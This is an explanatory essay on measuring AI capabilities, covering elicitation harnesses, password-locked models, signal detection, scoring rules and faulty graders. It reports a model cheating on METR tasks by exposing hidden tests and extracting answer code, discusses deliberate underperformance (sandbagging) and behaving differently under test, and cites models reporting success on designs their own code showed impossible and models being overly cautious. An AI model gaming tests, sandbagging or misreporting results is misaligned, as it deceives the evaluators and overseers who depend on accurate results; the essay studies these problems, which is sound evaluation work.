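| Prompt | Includes facts the model lacks | Explains the answer format | Says that the request is authorised |
| Tools and scaffold | Adds a search engine | Keeps earlier work available | Asks again after a refusal |
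| Compute | Adds attempts with feedback on errors | Lets a long attempt finish | Usually nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Teaches new facts or methods | Teaches the answer format | Trains away refusals |

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a capability conditionally, much as Harding and Sharadin do, but adds that the prompt must not itself provide the capability. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

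Extra compute usually helps only when a lack of compute was limiting the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs on Cybench, the set of hacking problems, to calculate what each model would have scored if every attempt had stopped at a cost of $0.80. Lifting the cap added 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3 for DeepSeek v4 Flash, but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which solved most of the problems it could solve for less than $0.80 each. The capped scores therefore understated what the models could do by very different amounts. On a test of investigating security breaches, the extra spending often went only to more database queries after the agent had already missed the crucial evidence.

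*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and that a fixed budget can understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. Models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they received minimal feedback on whether an answer was correct. This feedback gave them a way to check answers in addition to any extra compute, which someone using the model on an unsolved problem may not have.

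### Two scores on the same day

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so neither figure is a pass rate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

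ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every company's model the same Standard harness. This harness provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model must decide what to write in its notes, and only those visible notes carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses conversations that grow too long. Each harness produced a score at each of six reasoning-effort settings.

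| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter mainly removes an obstacle, because it preserves Astra's own work. At maximum effort, it also cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000. The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If Astra does no hidden reasoning at that setting, there is none to keep, so the gain of more than 60 points must come from how the adapter handles the conversation.

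OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had identified the same obstacle in July. It explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

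For someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, 99.9% is a better guide than 62.7%. But the higher score measures the model and software together, which is a reason not to treat it as Astra's true score and dismiss the lower one as an artefact of poor software. It is also so close to the maximum that we can't tell from it how much harder the games could become before Astra failed.

The lower score measures how well Astra plays when it has to manage its own memory by writing notes. ARC Prize defends this setup as a fair comparison between companies and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The common interface may still handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and a model trained to keep good notes would lose less without that access.

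Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison that TNW had itself published: Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's lead is large either way, but the published comparison includes a gain that came from the harness rather than the model.

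ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code. For one maze-like game, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. This harness supplies part of the problem-solving, since the computer carries out the search that the model would otherwise have to do itself. ARC Prize therefore treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help.

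### Models built to hide an ability

For an ordinary model, nobody knows how large the elicitation gap is, because nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would produce. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by creating a gap of known size. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password is the ceiling and the score without it is the floor. An elicitation method that works without the password can then be graded by

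recovery = (score after elicitation − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 65%, a method that reaches 55% has recovered 75% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Performance on fault-finding never reached its ceiling, however many demonstrations they used.

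The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their ceilings. This seriously limits tests of a model that is better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, since it rewards whatever correct answers the model happens to produce. It recovered most of the gap in programming and fault-finding but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never got a problem right. The method fails on the tasks with the lowest success rates per attempt because the model produces too few correct answers to reward.

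In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues extended the comparison to models protected by circuit-breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal activity so that its output on the protected subject becomes incoherent. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, could not. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it as the standard method.

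Le and colleagues think steering failed because it adds to the model's internal activity without setting it to a fixed level. They instead find the direction in which that activity differs between honest and withheld answers, then set the activity's position along it to the value for honest answers. In one small model, the position was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Performance stayed at the locked level until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. The simpler edit of setting the position to zero moves it only 29% of the way, which explains why it recovered only 26% of the performance gap.

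Setting the honest value recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning, on eleven models that the researchers had locked themselves. On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It failed on circuit-broken models. The method requires examples of the model's activity while it performs at its full ability. These are easy to get with the password, but much harder to get for an evaluator who doesn't know whether the model has hidden capabilities.

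A later study gives reason to doubt that fine-tuning is the safe choice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on the two kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*. Their own method adjusts a small fraction of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate one piece of text to another. The table gives accuracies, not shares of the gap.

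| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Show five worked examples | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Add random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tune a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
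| Adjust selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Simple prompts worked well on the password-locked models, but fine-tuning all the weights achieved almost nothing, leaving scores near the 25% that guessing among four options would give. This conflicts with the results of Le and colleagues. The number of demonstrations may partly explain the difference, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues describe fine-tuning runs with as few as sixteen. Their results also varied greatly between runs. Five repetitions of full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model averaged 28% with a spread of 17 points, so a single run could have suggested either success or failure.

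No method in the table is best for every model, and the same is true when researchers merely instruct a model to underperform. Niyigaba and colleagues found that five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have found most of Qwen's hidden ability and concluded that Mistral had none.

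Locked models may also not closely resemble the real problem. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, they needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock them as when the lock was added later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a password lock may be easier to undo than deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. An elicitation method that works on locked models might therefore still miss an ability hidden in some other way, though one that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere.

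### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model a new ability instead of revealing a hidden one, and the higher score then describes a different model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method alone doesn't determine which of these happens. Good demonstrations can teach behaviour that a model would never have produced without them, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

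There are two reasons to reject the objection for the locked models. First, a single demonstration restored the ability to program, and one demonstration can't teach that. Second, when Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations from one subject, its performance in the other recovered too. Worked mathematics problems don't teach programming, so the training must have undone the lock.

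Fine-tuning a similar model that never had the ability helps estimate how much of a locked model's gain comes from teaching. Suppose the same training raises the locked model from 25% to 70% and this control model from 25% to 35%. Teaching then accounts for perhaps 10 of the locked model's 45 points. Greenblatt and colleagues ran a related check by fine-tuning locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing useful. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small gain after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the demonstrations revealed a hidden ability.

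Editing a model's activity is even less likely to teach it the answers. Le and colleagues change no weights, and at each chosen layer they write the same value for every question, so the edit can't contain the answers. A random direction of the same size recovered about 0% of the gap in the released models, so not just any disturbance would have broken the lock. The edit also didn't reduce the unlocked model's accuracy. Most convincingly, a direction fitted on school science questions restored withheld answers about biological and cyber weapons.

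Outside the laboratory there is no password and no known ceiling. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the fact that a hidden ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training. They propose measuring how much information a model absorbs from the training examples:

absorbed information = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

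The loss is the number of bits needed to specify the right answer, given the probabilities the model assigns. A model that guesses among four options has a loss of 2 bits. Suppose training lowers the loss of two such models to 0.5 bits. If one model's loss drops after 20 examples, it has absorbed 20 × (2 − 0.5), or 30 bits. If the other's stays at 2 bits for 2,000 examples and then drops, it has absorbed 3,000 bits. Both models start and finish with the same accuracy, but the first probably had the ability already.

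This measure can show only that a model probably had the ability already. Donoway and colleagues develop it with theory and toy models, and they note that learning the answer format can produce an early drop in loss that has nothing to do with the ability. A few bits can also teach a model something new if it already knows the rest. A model that knows every step of a procedure except which of two valves to open first lacks one bit, and one example can supply it. Whether that example reveals the ability or teaches it is partly a matter of definition, but either way, the number of bits can be used to judge how easily other people could obtain the ability.

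### Inability or reluctance

Fine-tuning and edits change the model. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate inability from reluctance using its answers alone, provided that the test includes cases where the model should hold back. Sensitivity (d′) then reflects ability and the criterion reflects reluctance. A common measure of the criterion is

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

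which is positive for a cautious model, zero for a neutral one and negative for one that acts too readily.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a test of whether models call a tool when they should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy, 65% and 64%. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it is needed, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. The two models are about equally good at distinguishing when the tool is needed, but they err in opposite directions, so the remedy for one would make the other worse.

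To compare criteria across models, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a room that is very dry or dangerously wet. Each question has an evidence score u, the number of steps by which the tool would bring the room closer to normal. They tested 44 open models and fitted

P(yes) = σ(a(u − τ))

where the slope a measures sensitivity and τ is the score at which the model says yes half the time. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. The criterion was not set by size: two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had values of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose criterion the data determined well, 18 were too cautious.

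Dong and colleagues also asked 16 models whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "go ahead". In four of them, the apparent reluctance to use the tool was mostly a tendency to answer "no".

Dong and colleagues could also move the criterion on purpose. With steering, Mistral-24B called the tool on 55% of When2Call examples, up from 37%, and c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3 points. In a separate experiment, they trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. A rise in the number of correct actions after elicitation may therefore reflect only a greater readiness to act.

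The fitted values of τ are rough. Most models responded to whether a tool would help but not to how much, so the true curve is closer to a step. In nine of the 21 models, the rate of yes answers never reached 50%. The criterion on these questions also didn't consistently predict the criterion on other tests, so an evaluator has to measure it on the test in question.

Engineering problems separate ability from action more sharply, because a calculation shows exactly which designs are impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, asked 12 models to analyse steel beams and spinning disks, some loaded or spun beyond the point of collapse. The models could report each problem as solved or as impossible to solve. Here are three models' decisions, with d′ and c calculated from the published counts. Half a case was added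 to each count because a false-alarm rate of zero would otherwise make d′ and c infinite.

| Model | Impossible designs rejected | Valid designs rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 100% | too high to measure | near 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 63% | 1.6 | +1.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29 of 38 | 18 of 38 | 64% | 0.8 | −0.3 |

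Opus 5 and GPT-6-Luna make the right decision equally often, but Opus 5 hardly ever rejects a beam, while Luna rejects almost half of the valid designs. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain why Opus 5 accepts invalid beams. Some of the beams it accepted exceeded their limits by 10% to 30%, but when Yang and Wang asked it only for the limit, its errors were hundreds of times smaller than that.

They then wrote 80 new designs, half of them impossible, and changed the question. When they asked Opus 5 for a full analysis and gave it an explicit rule about when to decline, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs. When they asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, it rejected all 40 and none of the valid ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected all 20 impossible beams it was given with the feasibility question, after accepting several in full answers. In 10 of the 21 replies that wrongly reported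 success, Opus 5 also wrote that the design exceeded its limit, and in another five it gave a limit below the stated load or speed.

A stricter criterion for rejection could explain the whole difference. If Opus 5's d′ were 4.5 under both questions, it could reject every impossible design when asked about feasibility and half of them when asked for a full answer, without rejecting any valid designs in either set of 40. Yang and Wang caution that the feasibility question is a separate task and doesn't show what the model detected while writing a full answer. Still, an evaluator who saw only the full answers would be wrong to infer that Opus 5 can't recognise an impossible design.

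The changes in elicitation had the effects one would expect if calculation wasn't the problem. Giving Opus 5 a tool for running Python made no detectable difference, and in 22 of the 28 replies where it still accepted an impossible design, its own code had printed a limit below the load or speed. A prompt that announced a heavy penalty for wrong answers helped on the disks, where Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible designs to all 18, without rejecting any valid ones. But the same prompt led Claude Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of 20 valid beams. If the test had included only impossible designs, Haiku's increased caution could have looked like better judgement.

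Some settings change sensitivity and criterion together. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on factual questions in 168,000 trials, treating the probability a model gave its own answer as evidence that the answer was right. One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.1 to 2 moved the criterion, as Cacioli expected, but it also unexpectedly improved the separation between right and wrong answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, separation rose from 0.738 to 0.809 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Over the same temperature range, the base version of Llama 3 fell from 59% correct to 34%. Sensitivity here measures how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, so it can rise while the model answers fewer questions correctly.

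None of these calculations can detect a model that underperforms deliberately and skilfully. If a model answers at random on purpose, its hit and false-alarm rates are equal and its d′ is zero, the same as for a model with no ability at the task. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, neither its sensitivity nor its criterion will carry over to ordinary use. Clumsy underperformance is easier to spot, because consistently avoiding the right answer requires being able to identify it. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on school science questions, it scored 6.5%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

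## How do scoring rules change what a test shows?

An evaluator can get a very different result from the same attempts by changing the scoring, whereas elicitation changes what the model does in the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got time horizons of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours from the same runs, depending on how it scored them.

The difference comes from cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

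| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If evaluators count cheating as failure, the pass rate measures how often the model completes a task within the rules when it has the chance to break them. If they count cheating as success, the pass rate measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means, which mixes programming skill with skill at finding loopholes. If they discard runs with cheating, the pass rate measures how often the model succeeds on the runs where it did not cheat.

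None of these scoring rules directly measures what Sol could do if it never cheated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its pass rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. If x is the chance that a cheating run would have succeeded honestly, the honest pass rate is 0.3 + 0.4x. Counting cheating as failure gives this rate only if x is 0, and counting it as success only if x is 1. Discarding the cheating runs gives it only if x is 50%, the success rate on the other runs. That last condition is doubtful, because a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck. The honest pass rate is still between 30% and 70%, provided that the evaluator has caught all the cheating.

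METR considers none of the three horizons a robust measurement. All three depend on detecting cheating, which METR does with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The highest horizon is also far outside the test's range, since only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR instead used the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

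With so few long tasks, a few verdicts can change a horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* gives an older example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

### Partial credit

Unfinished work also needs a scoring rule. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a set of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take skilled people a median of about 1.6 hours. When an agent stops, the scoring software compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, and gives the task a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the benchmark's two measures for N tasks as

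partial = 100 × Σ s_i / N

binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

Each finished task adds the same amount to both measures, so the average score on the unfinished tasks, as a share, is (partial − binary) / (100 − binary). The last column of the table comes from this formula.

| Model | Binary | Partial | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
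| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 is ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but behind it on finished tasks. Chance could explain the reversal, because the partial scores are practically tied and the models differ by only five or six finished tasks out of 108. But the gap between partial credit and finished tasks is much too large for chance. If Opus 4.8 had passed each checkpoint independently 54.8% of the time, it would have passed all 27 checkpoints on a typical task less than once in a million attempts. It finished a fifth of the tasks, so the checkpoints it passed must be clustered within particular tasks.

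Binary scoring gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that fails only a final check. None of the models that *OSWorld 2.0* plots by task length completed a task longer than 163 minutes, so only partial credit could show differences between them on those tasks. Partial credit can also reveal different strengths in models with similar totals. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 and Opus 4.7 scored 43.9 on tasks that require visual and spatial precision. Opus 4.7 led 52.0 to 43.1 on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user something, though there were only six of these.

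An agent can fail before it reaches the visual part of a task, so the benchmark's designers also examined three models' runs and labelled each challenge as handled, blocked (the agent reached it and failed because of it) or untested. These labels are better evidence of component capabilities than either score.

Partial credit also depends on how much each checkpoint is worth. Suppose an expense claim has three checkpoints: filling in the form, attaching the receipts and entering the right amount. One agent does everything except the amount, and another gets only the amount right. With equal weights, the first scores 67% and the second 33%. If the amount is worth 60% and the other checkpoints 20% each, the first scores 40% and the second 60%. The employer would reject both claims, so the agents deserve partial credit only if someone will finish the job.

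Checkpoints can also reward the wrong work. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the scoring software checks only the places along the way, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. The designers used automated tests, human reviewers and trial runs by AI agents to look for such loopholes and for acceptable solutions that scored too low.

Scoring rules also have to cover tasks that produce no result. *RSIAgent* used 82 of the tasks, and one of them failed during set-up. The paper counts that task as zero, which lowers the highest possible score to 98.8% for a reason unrelated to the agent. It scores both versions of the agent this way, so the comparison between them is still fair. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) averages over all 108 tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in *RSIAgent*, even though the measures have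 the same names.

### Credit for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model can get full credit for a question it can't answer. If it knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options on the rest, then

pass rate = k + (1 − k)/4

which is the psychometric function with a guess rate of 25% and no lapses. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (pass rate − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

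A pass rate of 40% therefore becomes 20% after the correction. Out of 100 questions, the model can solve 20, guesses on the other 80 and gets 20 of those right. The correction doesn't change the ranking of models that answer every question, but it widens the gaps between their scores. Pass rates of 40% and 55% become 20% and 40%, so the second model can solve twice as many of the questions as the first without guessing.

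The correction fails if the model has partial knowledge. Suppose a model isn't certain of any answer but can rule out two of the four options on 60% of the questions. It gets half of those right and a quarter of the others, so it also scores 40%, but it would be wrong to say that it "knows 20%". False beliefs cause the opposite error, because a model that has learned common misconceptions can score below 25%, which would make k negative. And if a model leaves questions blank when it is unsure, there are no lucky guesses to remove. In threshold measurements, *Fitting the psychometric function* warns that fixing the guess rate at a wrong value can bias the threshold by an unknown amount.

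An examiner can make the same correction by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer. With 40 right and 60 wrong, the score is 40 − 20 = 20. A blind guess then gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time, so it gains nothing on average.

A larger penalty also discourages educated guesses. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses w points and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)w points from answering. This is above zero only if p/(1 − p) is greater than w. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner should therefore set

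w = t/(1 − t)

which is 1 for a confidence of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this rule to existing benchmarks and stating it in the instructions. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, w is zero, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The table shows the effect on two imaginary models that both know 60 answers out of 100. The careful one leaves the other 40 questions blank, and the guesser answers them all and gets 10 right.

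| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than | Careful model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests reward bluffing, which helps to explain why models still state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Their survey of scoring rules shows that this incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how much training for these tests contributes to the problem.

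Penalties also make the score depend on how well the model judges its own confidence and adjusts to the stated threshold, as well as on what it knows. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method failed to train models to behave differently at different thresholds, and presents a new method meant to fix this. A model could therefore score poorly at a threshold of 90% because it doesn't know the answers or because it answers when its confidence is too low. Reporting right, wrong and blank answers separately would help distinguish these causes and let readers apply the penalty that suits their own use.

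### Faulty graders

All these rules assume that the grader can recognise a correct answer. Graders are often language models or automated tests, and both make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts (a different quantity from d′), and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The answers it accepts are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones, so

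observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, a grader produces these pass rates.

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% |

At a true rate of 1%, more than two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. The two errors cancel where the wrongly accepted answers equal the wrongly rejected ones, at a true rate of

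(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

which is 0.02/0.12, or 16.7%, for this grader. A grader can therefore make a weak model look better and a strong one look worse, which shrinks the difference between them.

If people check a sample of the grader's verdicts, the evaluator can estimate both error rates and solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

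For an observed rate of 2.88%, this gives 0.0088/0.88, or 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the specificity, and would fall to 0.4% if the specificity were 97.5% instead of 98%. Even if people checked 500 wrong answers to estimate the specificity, its standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, which is too large to show that the true rate is above zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is close to zero. Using one set of checks for several models also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. That assumption would fail if, for example, a stronger model's wrong answers were more convincing.

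A grader that rarely flags defects can make them seem less common than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that looks for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions, and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. The paper roughly estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%. It also claims that a reported rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, which is right if nobody knows what share of defects the judge catches. But if that share were known to be 20%, and the judge raised no false alarms, zero reports in 1,000 cases would put a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the true rate, compared with 0.3% for a perfect judge.

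### Correct programs that fail the tests

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, contains 500 reported software problems. A model gets credit for a problem if its fix passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

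Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 coding problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so correct programs that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

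The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model often failed. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the tests for all 82 rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could have caused most of the remaining failures.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included details from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text, which suggests they had seen some of the material in training. So models failed some problems they were able to solve and passed others only from memory. Auditing failed problems also tends to miss tests that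 are too lenient, because models pass them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes, and for 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers chose this as the main flaw more often than any other. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so some broken tasks can still be passed.

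### How a ceiling moves a threshold

If a grader rejects some correct work at every level of difficulty, the pass rate can't reach 100% even on the easiest tasks. This ceiling has the same effect as a lapse rate. If the fitted curve doesn't allow for it, the estimated threshold can be too high or too low.

Suppose a model succeeds on 99.9% of six-minute tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's formula to those two points gives a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 4.1 hours. If a faulty grader then rejected 5% of the model's correct work, the two pass rates would drop to 94.9% and 57%. The 80% horizon would fall to 1.3 hours, but the 50% horizon would rise to 12.8 hours, even though the pass rate had fallen at every length. This is because the lost passes on short tasks make the curve shallower, so it takes longer to fall from 57% to 50%. If the model succeeded on only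 40% of the eight-hour tasks, the same grader would instead lower the 50% horizon, from 6.3 hours to 4.3. In that case the curve is already below 50% at eight hours, so making it shallower moves the 50% point towards shorter tasks.

A shallower curve had also raised Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, so the horizon fell when Barry changed the model's failures on short tasks to successes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), where he reports that test, explains that a 90% success rate on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% is enough to distort the fit. The fitting method maximises the logarithm of the probability of the results. A failure lowers this logarithm by 6.9 if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 2.3 if it predicted 90%, so a few surprising failures can outweigh many ordinary results.

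Barry also tried a curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, loosely based on how often people fail trivial tasks. That may be reasonable for a model's occasional slips, but it would be far too high for a benchmark where 16% of the problems are flawed. In simulations of experiments on human vision, Wichmann and Hill found that a fixed ceiling gave good estimates only if it was within about one percentage point of the true value. When the ceiling was fixed at 100%, adding trials made the results more misleading, because the margin of error shrank around a wrong estimate. They recommend estimating the ceiling from the data within narrow limits, and report that this leaves almost no bias. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, questions whether the bias stays that small regardless of where the experimenter places the stimuli.

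For AI tests, reading the failed attempts at the easiest tasks is often more informative than estimating the ceiling. A fitted ceiling of 95% could mean that the model made a mistake on one task in twenty or that the grader rejected one correct answer in twenty, and the failed attempts can show which happened.

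## What can a dangerous-capability evaluation establish?

Mistakes in elicitation and scoring are most serious in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone else do so, for example by breaking into protected computer systems or making a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. One valid success shows that the model can do the task under the tested conditions, but failures only put an upper limit on how often it succeeds with the elicitation and scoring that the evaluator used.

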